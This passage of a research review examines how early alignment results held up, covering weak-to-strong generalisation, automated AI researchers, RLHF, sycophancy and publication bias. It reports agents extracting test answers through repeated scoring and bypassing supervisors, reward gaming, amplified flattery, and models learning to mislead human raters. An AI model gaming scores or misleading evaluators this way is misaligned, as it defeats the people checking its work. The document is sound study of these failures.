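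Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of saved versions of language models from different stages of pretraining. Weak-to-strong generalisation was absent at first and emerged fairly abruptly as pretraining progressed. They also proved that, under certain conditions, pretraining can place a model close enough to a good solution for weak labels to improve it, until the supervisor's bias stops further progress. The effect therefore depends on pretraining, but this experiment can't separate leakage from general ability, because a model that has read more text has both seen more science questions and learned more science.

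### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents had nearly closed the gap on a version of this problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe giving nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of raising PGR. Each copy had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools. The agents devised methods, ran experiments, posted findings to a shared forum and sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR score. Wen had also led the work on ICM.

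The supervisor was a model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. The task, predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, resembles the reward modelling on which the OpenAI team had done worst. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 23 per cent at best. The agents reached 97 per cent in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

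These figures compare people and agents doing different jobs. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also had several times as many working hours and could request scores without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this repeated scoring effectively turned their test data into validation data. An agent could train a model from many random starts, keep whichever scored best, and use that model to train the next generation.

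Some agents went further and used the score to extract correct answers. Suppose there are 1,000 test questions and a gap of 20 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling. Changing one prediction from wrong to right raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and PGR by 0.5. An agent can therefore submit two sets of predictions that differ in one answer, see which scores higher, and learn the correct answer to that question. The agents did this for the five predictions they were least sure of. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

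On maths and coding tasks, agents found ways to ignore the supervisor altogether. The most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so one agent told the student to choose it every time. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, or worked out which language model had written each solution and how reliable that model was. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries. Disqualifying them doesn't remove the milder advantage gained by making many honest attempts and choosing among them by test score.

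Out-of-distribution testing, the usual safeguard, failed here because the test data contained the same patterns as the maths and coding data, so methods that exploited those patterns did well on both. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

One of the best methods, with a PGR of 93 per cent, used CCS again. It fitted a CCS probe to the student's activations and used the weak labels to decide which end of the probe's direction meant "better", which CCS could not do by itself. It gave more weight to training examples on which the probe and the supervisor agreed, then adjusted the student to give confident answers that stayed the same when the two replies were swapped. The final predictions averaged 16 trained models, and averaging tends to raise accuracy regardless of the labels, so a strict comparison would need a ceiling averaged in the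 same way.

### Transfer to other tasks and to production

To see whether the methods worked elsewhere, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to maths and coding. They allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to change the methods. Anthropic gives the results:

| Method | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best on chat | 94% | 47% |
| Second method | 75% | Worse than no improvement |

The best method's 47 per cent on coding was still about double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second method relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code than for maths. These results are better evidence than the 97 per cent, because the agents hadn't developed the methods on these tasks, but they come from the same small models.

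The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, with data on which chat replies people find helpful. The improvement was half a point, within the range of random variation. Anthropic's summary describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but according to the research post, the method tested had recovered 78 per cent of the gap on chat. The test therefore doesn't show how the highest-scoring method would have performed.

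The method in question corrects the supervisor's labels using the student's own opinion. Suppose the student gives reply A a 70 per cent chance of being better, the supervisor prefers B, and the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time on pairs like this one. The revised probability for A is

(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28 ÷ 0.46, or about 61 per cent

so the corrected label favours A. If the student gives A only 52 per cent, the same calculation gives about 42 per cent and the supervisor's label stands. On the production data, the student's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to bring out what the model knew, since they asked only for a single letter and did not let it reason first. They tried only one of the agents' methods, so the failure is weak evidence against the approach in general. It does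 support their observation that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

### What a stand-in can show

In their first paper, the researchers named the two important differences between the toy setting and its target. They judged that both would inflate the results, but could not say by how much. Failure on the stand-in is therefore more informative than success. If plain training recovers only about 10 per cent of the gap on reward modelling under favourable conditions, it will probably not be enough under harder ones. But a PGR of 80 per cent on language tasks is compatible with almost any result in the real case, since making imitation trivial was enough to bring the PGR close to zero.

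Even the negative conclusion is only probable, because the stand-in is harder than the real problem in some respects. Human supervisors know far more than a GPT-2-level model, and they can use tools and take time to think. Burns and colleagues also hoped that the gap in practice would correspond to about a ten-thousandfold difference in computation, much less than the widest gap they tested.

Researchers could narrow the uncertainty by varying one difference at a time. To measure the effect of leakage, they might pretrain three otherwise identical models, removing none, half or all of the text that resembles the test questions. Leakage would hardly matter if PGR went from 80 to 78 to 76 per cent, but most of the original result would depend on it if PGR went from 80 to 50 to 20. For imitation, Burns and colleagues suggest having schoolchildren label data for a strong model, which would replace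 a small model's mistakes with human ones.

Such tests would still be indirect because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can directly measure whether success on a training task carries over to a task whose results nobody can evaluate. They suggest either understanding generalisation well enough to predict it or finding better ways to evaluate the real task. EleutherAI similarly concludes that even if a model generalised as developers hoped, they would need a check more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

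The automated researchers have made this more pressing. They raised PGR from 23 to 97 per cent in five days, which shows that the stand-in is highly tractable, at least for one pair of small models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports wider transfer for agents working on failures that people can already measure. But the gain in PGR left the known differences between that score and the real problem unchanged. At 97 per cent, PGR on that dataset also has almost no room left to distinguish a method that would work with human supervisors from one that works only with a small model as supervisor. People devised PGR, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to devise their own measures eventually, and warn that hidden flaws in those measures would carry over into all the research that optimises them.

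## Learning from human preferences: a first result that carried over

Training on human ratings has succeeded for work that people can judge, although weak-to-strong research starts from the worry that those ratings will fail once AI systems' work becomes too hard for people to judge. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on a reward model fitted to people's choices. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind reported that this worked for simulated robots and video games. By 2022 the same method had made GPT-3 much better at following instructions.

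### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The network that chooses its actions is the policy. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for how well a robot has scrambled an egg. People can still watch two attempts and say which is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such judgements in a loop whose parts run at the same time:

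1. The policy acts, which produces recordings of its behaviour.
2. A person watches two clips of one to two seconds each and picks the better one, or calls it a tie.
3. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit all the choices so far.
4. The policy trains on the reward model's scores.

If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips, then

probability that the person prefers clip 1 = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

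Suppose the reward model gives one clip of a walking robot a total reward of 2 and another a total of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. The loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person prefers the first clip, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if they prefer the second. In the second case, training raises the second clip's score relative to the first. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the predicted probability from 73 to 71 per cent.

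For language models, the clip becomes a whole answer with a single score, and the formula stays the same.

### Robots and Atari games, 2017

The basic idea was older, but earlier systems had learned only simple tasks, such as controlling a machine with four degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues tried eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true score from the agent but used it to check the agent's behaviour against the real goal. For comparison, they trained other agents directly on the true score. Episodes normally end when the robot falls over, which gives the agent a clue about the goal even without a score, so they also made all episodes the same length.

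With 700 comparisons per robotics task, agents nearly matched those trained on the true score. Human comparisons were usually at least half as useful as comparisons generated from the true score, and at best equally useful. On one task they were more useful, because the raters had been told to favour a robot that stood upright.

The Atari results were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. The agent never got past the first level of *Qbert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In *Enduro*, a driving game, it beat an agent trained on the true score with the same algorithm. An agent rarely overtakes a car by accident, but the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human feedback came from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

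The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, even though they had no formula for scoring a backflip. Cost had been the main obstacle to using human feedback with large networks, which need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

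### Summaries, 2019 and 2020

Ibarz and colleagues extended the method in 2018 by adding human demonstrations, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues then applied it to GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They used 5,000 comparisons to train the model to continue stories in a cheerful style, and raters preferred its continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time.

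Summarisation went less well. At this stage the method satisfied the raters but did not produce the summaries the researchers wanted. After 60,000 comparisons, raters preferred the model's summaries to ones people had written, but the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters did not prefer its summaries to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were treating copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. When choosing the best of four summaries of online posts, the researchers agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time but with the raters only 46 per cent.

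Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, responded by working more closely with the raters. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a chat room and monitored agreement throughout. When choosing between two summaries, raters now agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using these comparisons to the original posters' own summaries 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. The models trained using the comparisons had learned to write longer summaries, which explained part of the gain. After a correction for length, raters still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter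 model's summaries to the human ones about 65 per cent of the time. This model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, though it had been trained to summarise only Reddit posts.

The comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, and the team could not afford to spend as much on high-quality human summaries for the imitation models. Without that baseline, the experiment doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of money than good examples.

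### Instructions, 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from one task to almost anything OpenAI's customers asked for. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts and ranked the models' answers to 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, giving 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 prompts without human labels. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

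Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For the largest InstructGPT, the comparisons came out as follows:

| Alternative of the same size | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained on the contractors' model answers | 73% |
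| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a public collection of tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, another public collection | 79% |

The prompt in the second row was a serious baseline, since two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prompt and the team used the better of the two. The test prompts came from customers whose data had not appeared in training. Raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the raters who had.

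Progress on other measures was uneven. On tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. It was less toxic when asked to be respectful, but no less biased. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the false premise and offered several explanations. It also usually obeyed harmful instructions, because its training had prioritised helpfulness.

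The final reinforcement learning stage took less than 2 per cent of the computation used for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' language tasks, investing more in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

### Why robots were a useful guide to language

A walking robot has little in common with a chatbot, but the main difficulty in the 2017 experiments was the same as in the later papers, which was to turn a small amount of human judgement into a signal that could train a large network. The outputs in the later papers were more complicated.

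The measures were also close to the goals. In 2017 the researchers checked the agents against the true scores, and in 2022 they measured how helpful answers were by asking people which ones they preferred. The second measure is a proxy, since the raters had not written the prompts and could misread what a customer wanted. But it is much closer to its goal than, say, reconstruction error is to the usefulness of a sparse autoencoder.

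The method worked better with larger models. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of training comparisons raised it by about 1.1. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy also clearly beat the smaller one. If the method had worked only on small models, its performance would have fallen as the models grew.

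There is evidence from other groups, but less than the list of papers suggests, because Paul Christiano was an author of all four. Ziegler and colleagues cite Böhm and colleagues, who independently trained a summariser on human ratings in 2019. In 2024 a group mostly from universities ran a standard version of the method on two open models. Human approval again rose, but the answers barely became more correct, which is the method's most serious limit.

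### Too much pressure on the reward model

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and a policy can learn to exploit the model's errors. This reward gaming appeared in the first paper, when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this, because raters could see the odd behaviour and rank it lower.

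Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect by training policies with increasing pressure against an early reward model. People liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores pointed in the opposite direction to human preferences. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

reward = reward model's score − β × ln(probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the original model)

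If the new policy is 20 times as likely as the original to write a summary, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. The penalty limits how much the policy exploits the reward model's errors but doesn't correct them.

### Flattery

Some of those errors come from the raters. Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. It also cites 2025 studies in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100 per cent of the time, and took either side of a moral conflict depending on who was asking.

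Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can amplify a small bias. In an idealised version of RLHF, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

original probability × exp(s × reward)

where s is the strength of the training. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief and the original model agrees 20 per cent of the time. Agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction earns 0. With s = 1, the weights are 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 for agreement and 0.8 for correction, so the trained model agrees 40 per cent of the time. With s = 2, it agrees 65 per cent of the time.

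Training can increase flattery even when corrections earn more on average. Suppose instead that every correction earns 1, while 99 per cent of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 1 per cent, which are unusually charming, earn 10. Corrections have the higher average reward, and weak training (s = 0.1) lowers agreement from 20 to 19 per cent. But at s = 1, the large reward for charming answers raises agreement to 95 per cent. A researcher who tested only the weaker setting would conclude that the training reduces flattery.

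Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake higher than correction. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong answer or an objection to a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and correction scored higher on the rest. The team also generated several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the theory predicts, generating more answers increased flattery on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

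The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. In the first example above, a penalty of 1 returns agreement to 20 per cent. Shapira and colleagues did not test this remedy in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced flattery. Developers can apply the penalty only if they can tell that the user is wrong, which is feasible for trivia but much harder for an original proof.

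### Answers that only look correct

Flattery is easy to recognise once someone checks the facts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for errors that people miss even when they check. They used two tasks with known answers, which they hid from the raters. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to judge whether the choice was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to read it and run their own tests.

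The team trained one model on judgements of such arguments, another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and a third on a stand-in for programmers' judgements. People then assessed answers from before and after the training:

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Rater error | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
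| General chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Simple program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, raters did worse than chance. They spent at least as much time on the later answers, so lack of effort doesn't explain this. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often when defending a wrong answer. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

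The programming result partly reflects the study's design. Wen and colleagues lacked enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. Their raters checked programs in roughly this way, but a developer might use a stricter reward. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were short. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more correct and misled people far less, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

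They also tried to detect the incorrect programs with a probe. A similar probe had detected flawed code with an AUROC of 0.993 when other researchers had trained the model to sabotage programs. Their probe did little better than guessing on the errors that arose from ordinary training. This gives some support to Smith and colleagues' doubts about deception detectors built on easy cases.

### How the statement of the problem changes the estimate

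Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. Following everyday instructions is such a task. For example, most people can tell a good short story from a bad one, even if they can't write a good one themselves. The first result was a good guide to how tractable it would be to make language models follow instructions. More comparisons, better-trained raters and larger models all brought further progress.

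"Supervise work that people cannot judge" removes the condition the method depends on, and more effort of the same kind may achieve nothing. Suppose raters are wrong 58.5 per cent of the time on every question, as they were on average in the worst case above, and make their mistakes independently. A developer who pays three raters per question and takes the majority view will get labels that are wrong 63 per cent of the time. More training data with the same bias would only teach the reward model the raters' mistakes more accurately. Even so, Wen and colleagues studied a mild version of the problem, because people with unlimited time had already established the correct answers. Without those answers, the researchers would have seen only the rise in approval.

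The original papers stated this limit. Stiennon and colleagues left tasks that people can't easily evaluate to future research. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were not directly facing the problems specific to superhuman systems, and they generally told raters to skip prompts that required expertise the raters lacked. They saw some hope in InstructGPT's ability to answer questions about code and follow instructions in French, both rare in its training data. But a French speaker can check a French answer, so this is evidence that training carries over to work that people could judge but haven't, which is easier than carrying over to work they can't judge.

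RLHF may still form part of a solution. Several proposals for supervising stronger systems include it, for example to train AI systems that help raters find mistakes. The 2017 result is good evidence that RLHF works when the ratings are sound, but it doesn't show whether raters with this help could accurately judge the work of a system more capable than they are.

Describing both problems as "aligning AI with human preferences" hides the difference between them. Suppose that doubling the work on human feedback would solve 30 per cent of the instruction-following problem but only 1 per cent of the problem of work that people cannot judge, and that the second problem accounts for nine-tenths of their combined importance. The doubling would then solve 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 1, or 3.9 per cent of the combined problem. A reader who applied the 30 per cent figure to both would overestimate their combined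 tractability almost eightfold, even though the experiments behind that figure were sound.

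## What the cases share and where they differ

Human feedback is the only one of the six methods for which later tests mostly improved on the first result, and it has succeeded only on work that people can judge. Stricter comparisons reduced the first results for ICM, SAEs, steering vectors and CCS. Other researchers reproduced the weak-to-strong generalisation result, but nobody knows whether the method would work with human supervisors, or whether CCS would work in the setting it was meant for.

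### Six first results side by side

The months below run from the first paper's publication. A serious test here means the first later publication that compared the method with a simpler baseline or tried it on a harder task. A change of opinion has no publication date, so the table uses the date of the document that best marks it: the Google paper on CCS, DeepMind's decision to give SAEs a lower priority, the critical review *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, and the InstructGPT paper. Another reader could reasonably move any of these dates by several months.

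| Method, first paper | Claim and setting | Measure | Missing baseline | First serious test | Changed view | Who ran the tests | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, December 2022 | Answers yes-no questions without labels, on ten standard datasets | Accuracy | Untrained probe | 3 months | 12 months | Roger, then a Google team | Works where truth is the most prominent difference |
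| ICM, June 2025 | A model's own labels train it as well as correct ones, on standard tests | Accuracy | Randomly labelled examples | 7 months | Too early to date | A team that partly overlaps with the authors of the revised paper | Brings out what a model already knows, on convenient data |
| SAEs, October 2023 | Activations split into understandable features, in a one-layer model | Reconstruction, ratings of features | Linear probes, partly random autoencoders | 15 months | 17 months | Several groups, including developers of SAEs | Exploring data, suggesting hypotheses |
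| Steering vectors, August 2023 | Adding a direction changes behaviour, in GPT-2-XL | Printed outputs, averages | Prompting a model that follows instructions | 11 months | 15 months | Other groups | A shift on average, unreliable for single inputs |
| Weak-to-strong, December 2023 | A student beats its weaker supervisor, with pairs of models | PGR | None that alters the basic finding | 6 months | No clear change | The original team, then EleutherAI | The basic effect |
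| Human feedback, June 2017 | Comparisons can train an agent, in simulated robots and Atari games | True score | None of importance | 27 months | 57 months (upwards) | Mostly the original authors | Following everyday instructions |

The four results that shrank all met a serious test within 15 months, whereas researchers took almost five years to show that human feedback worked on general instructions. One good counterexample can reduce a claim, but extending the claim about human feedback required larger models, tens of thousands of new comparisons and a series of harder tasks.

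Few of the people who ran the critical tests opposed the method they were testing. Those who wanted to use a method had the strongest reason to find out whether it worked. Fabien Roger, whose *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* supplied the untrained probes, called the research direction interesting and promising. The Google team had hoped to build a deception detector with CCS, and the DeepMind team had released its own SAEs.

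### Which gap, and for which reason

The main problem with the ICM results was a missing baseline. Prompts with randomly labelled examples closed over half of the gap to correct labels on the three main datasets, though they did worse than simply asking the model on the blog-post task. When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned models on labels made with such prompts, they closed between 62 and 96 per cent of the gap on the same three datasets. The problems with the steering vector results were more often selected examples and averages that hid failures. The main problem with the SAE results was that they measured reconstruction, and better reconstruction did not lead to better detectors.

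Selection of examples hardly matters for CCS, because the first paper averaged its results over ten datasets and all its prompts. The paper's missing baseline matters on the easy datasets. The setting matters most, because in ordinary film reviews no other feature is as prominent as the truth of the claim, while in the cases that worry alignment researchers another feature might be.

The setting also helped CCS in a less visible way. Burns and colleagues balanced the correct answers in every dataset, which is routine, but someone without labels cannot check that the answers are balanced. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a forum post from August 2023, pointed out that the method might therefore depend on the labels it was supposed to do without, and reported that imbalance impairs it. Later tests found this impairment only in some conditions.

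Almost all the doubt about weak-to-strong generalisation comes from its toy setting. Human feedback also began in a toy setting, one even less like its final application, but this did little harm because teaching a robot to backflip already posed the main difficulty of the later work. Having a small language model supervise a large one leaves out the hard part, which is the student's ability to predict its supervisor's mistakes. Whether a toy setting contains the hard part matters much more than how closely it resembles the final application. When human feedback results do mislead, the cause is the measure, because approval can rise while correctness stays the same.

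### Easy parts first

A first result can overstate how tractable a problem is, even if the experiment is flawless and the paper's claims are modest, because researchers sensibly begin with the part they expect to be easiest. In a hypothetical problem with ten parts of equal value, the easiest part takes one researcher-month, and each of the others takes twice as long as the one before.

| Parts solved | Months for the latest part | Total months | Share of the problem solved |
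|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 5 | 16 | 31 | 50% |
| 7 | 64 | 127 | 70% |
| 10 | 512 | 1,023 | 100% |

The team solves 20 per cent of the problem in the first three months. Anyone who extrapolates from that rate expects to finish in 15 months, but the whole problem takes almost 70 times that long. Early progress is fast because the team chose well where to start. A team that picked its first part at random would need about 102 months on average to solve that part.

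Readers would judge tractability better by thinking in doublings of effort. In this example, each doubling of total effort solves roughly another 10 per cent of the problem, the same baseline that Kwa uses for problems in general. Human feedback has also kept improving with diminishing returns. Each doubling of the comparisons used to train the summary reward model added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, so going from 32,000 to 64,000 comparisons should gain no more than going from 8,000 to 16,000, while requiring four times as many additional comparisons.

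The more serious error is to put the hard part on the curve when nobody has started on it. For CCS, more datasets and better probes could raise accuracy on questions people can answer, but they would not show how to tell a model's own knowledge from that of a well-informed person it simulates. Progress on the other nine parts would look the same whether that part is the tenth on the list, at 512 months, or impossible.

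### What gets published and passed on

Suppose twenty teams each spend a month on a different idea for detecting lies, and two of the ideas seem to work. Those two teams write papers, and most of the others move on. Everything in the two papers may be true, but someone who reads only those papers won't know that the other eighteen ideas failed.

McGreivy and Hakim provide a rare measurement of this effect, in the literature on solving fluid equations with machine learning. They found 82 articles that compared the speed of a machine-learning method with that of a standard one. The machine-learning method was faster in 76 and slower in 4, and the outcome was similar or mixed in 2. They also examined a random sample of abstracts from the wider field. Of the 232 that mentioned positive or negative experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only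 negative ones.

A high success rate could simply mean that the methods are good, so McGreivy and Hakim looked for a case in which the true answer was already known. Researchers in the field know that physics-informed neural networks, a popular family of methods, are much slower than standard solvers. In a random sample of 60 articles using these networks on fluid problems, 5 mentioned relative speed in the abstract and only 7 mentioned it anywhere. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard solver, 61 mentioned it in the abstract. The omissions are hard to explain unless authors tend to leave out comparisons they expect to lose, although McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence and not proof.

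Alignment research may be less skewed toward publishing positive results than other fields. DeepMind published a long account of its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, and Kantamneni and Engels published a reversal of their own earlier post. But nobody has counted the other teams that had disappointing results and didn't publish them.

People also overstate results as they pass them on. Roger thought that readers of the CCS paper had "got a bit carried away with the approximate takeaway" from its experiments. The team had trained a separate probe for each dataset, but a figure in a forum post about the paper showed a single probe direction beside a claim about many tasks, which could suggest that one probe had handled them all. When Roger trained a single probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well, so this misreading turned out to be nearly harmless, though readers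 could not have known that beforehand.

### Unequal tuning

Researchers know their own method best and have the most reason to improve it. By Burns's account, CCS went through several major redesigns. At first, nothing suggested that the idea worked. A version based on PCA then worked some of the time, the next version looked for two clusters, and the team arrived at the consistency loss only after another round of experiments. This is ordinary, careful research, but it gives the published method an advantage over a baseline that somebody set up once.

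Burns and colleagues strengthened their main baseline by shifting the models' answers so that each option came up half the time, which raised average accuracy from 62.8 to 67.2 per cent. Without that step, the gain from CCS would have been 8.4 percentage points instead of 4. A less scrupulous team could have left the adjustment out without making any false statement.

Sometimes authors lack the knowledge to build a strong baseline. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten comparisons in their field, and in nine of them the better conventional method was at least a hundred times faster than the one used in the article. They note that choosing the right algorithm can be difficult even for people with years of experience designing them, and that the machine-learning community often lacks this expertise. Where the machine-learning method still did better, its advantage was smaller, and two claimed thousandfold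 speed-ups fell to sevenfold.

Researchers who correct early results are subject to the same bias in the other direction, because they haven't spent months improving the method they are testing. SAEs did badly at steering in *AxBench*, then did much better when other researchers chose the features more carefully. Some readers of the large probing study also thought that using a single layer was unfair to SAEs, and one suggested running every method on a range of layers.

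### What the corrections cost, and why they came late

Several of the corrections took fewer resources than the experiments they corrected. Roger's untrained probes needed little beyond working code. He warned that the published versions of the code contained major bugs, but the CCS team answered many of his questions. The difference was larger for ICM, whose search took hours, while prompts with random labels took a few minutes. Each new label in the search requires the model to process every example labelled so far, so twice as many examples take about four times the computation. Tan and colleagues reached their main finding about steering vectors by looking at results for each question instead of an average, without needing a rival method.

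Testing whether a result holds for the hard part of a problem tends to take more work. Farquhar and colleagues had to design datasets in which truth competed with something else, and they ran each method from 50 random starts. Testing whether human feedback teaches models to mislead people required raters with time to check each answer. By the time that study appeared in September 2024, 87 months after the first paper, millions of people were using models trained with human feedback.

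The effort needed to run a test explains only part of the delay, however. The partly random autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* were no harder to train than ordinary ones, but that study came 28 months after the first large demonstration. The easy test of ICM took longer to appear than the easy test of CCS, even though the CCS case had already shown what to look for.

The first papers left out these simple comparisons, and for CCS part of the reason may be a misleading pilot check. Burns recalled once trying random directions in a single narrow setting, where they did little better than chance, so there was little reason to repeat the test on ten datasets. Burns and colleagues also wanted to know whether activations could reveal more than the model's output, so they compared CCS with the output.

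People close to a project can also overlook a comparison that is obvious to a colleague. Kantamneni and Engels believed only an SAE could have exposed the accidental clues in their datasets. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, suggested checking this with an ordinary probe, which to their surprise found the same clues.

Some of the corrective evidence was already in the first papers, but readers were slow to recognize its significance. The CCS paper included the scores for PCA, and its introduction mentioned that the top PCA direction often finds truth. Five months later, Emmons's post drew general attention to what this implied about CCS's special loss. Panickssery and colleagues reported the average in which adding the sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophancy. The weak-to-strong paper included the test that brought its effect close to zero.

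Incentives probably matter too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream AI researchers seldom replicate published experiments independently and get little reward for breaking them. It proposes that alignment researchers treat every safety claim as provisional until other teams have tried to break it, and that institutions reward these attempts as highly as discoveries. Researchers tested all six methods here without such a reward, but the methods were prominent enough for a test to attract attention. The argument applies more strongly to the many results that few people read.

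McGreivy and Hakim suggest that journals review the question, method and baselines before anyone runs the experiment, and promise to publish whatever the result. Authors would then no longer risk publication by choosing a strong baseline. This approach suits planned comparisons better than exploratory work like that which produced CCS, where the method kept changing. Running baselines can also become more common without new rules. By 2026 Canavan and colleagues were using both an untrained probe and randomly labelled examples as standard comparisons, though it helped that Roger was one of the authors.

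### Six cases do not give a rate

These six cases are well documented partly because of how they turned out, so the fact that four of the first results shrank doesn't mean that two-thirds of all first results do. Suppose that 20 of 100 first results later shrink, and that half of those get a detailed write-up, compared with 5 per cent of the results that hold. The literature then contains 10 detailed accounts of results that shrank and 4 of results that held. Someone who studied all 14 would estimate the rate of shrinkage at 71 per cent instead of the true 20 per cent.

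The bias can also run the other way. Few people test obscure results, and an untested result looks like one that has survived testing. The table includes intervals only for methods that someone eventually tested, so the typical delay is probably longer than these cases suggest.

Studies that choose their sample in advance avoid much of this problem. Other fields have several such studies, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) collects some of their results. Large replication projects reproduced 36 per cent of the results they tested in psychology and 61 per cent in experimental economics. Another team requested the data and code for 204 randomly chosen *Science* papers and could reproduce the findings of only 26 per cent. In machine learning, one researcher tried to rebuild 255 papers from their text alone and succeeded with 63.5 per cent.

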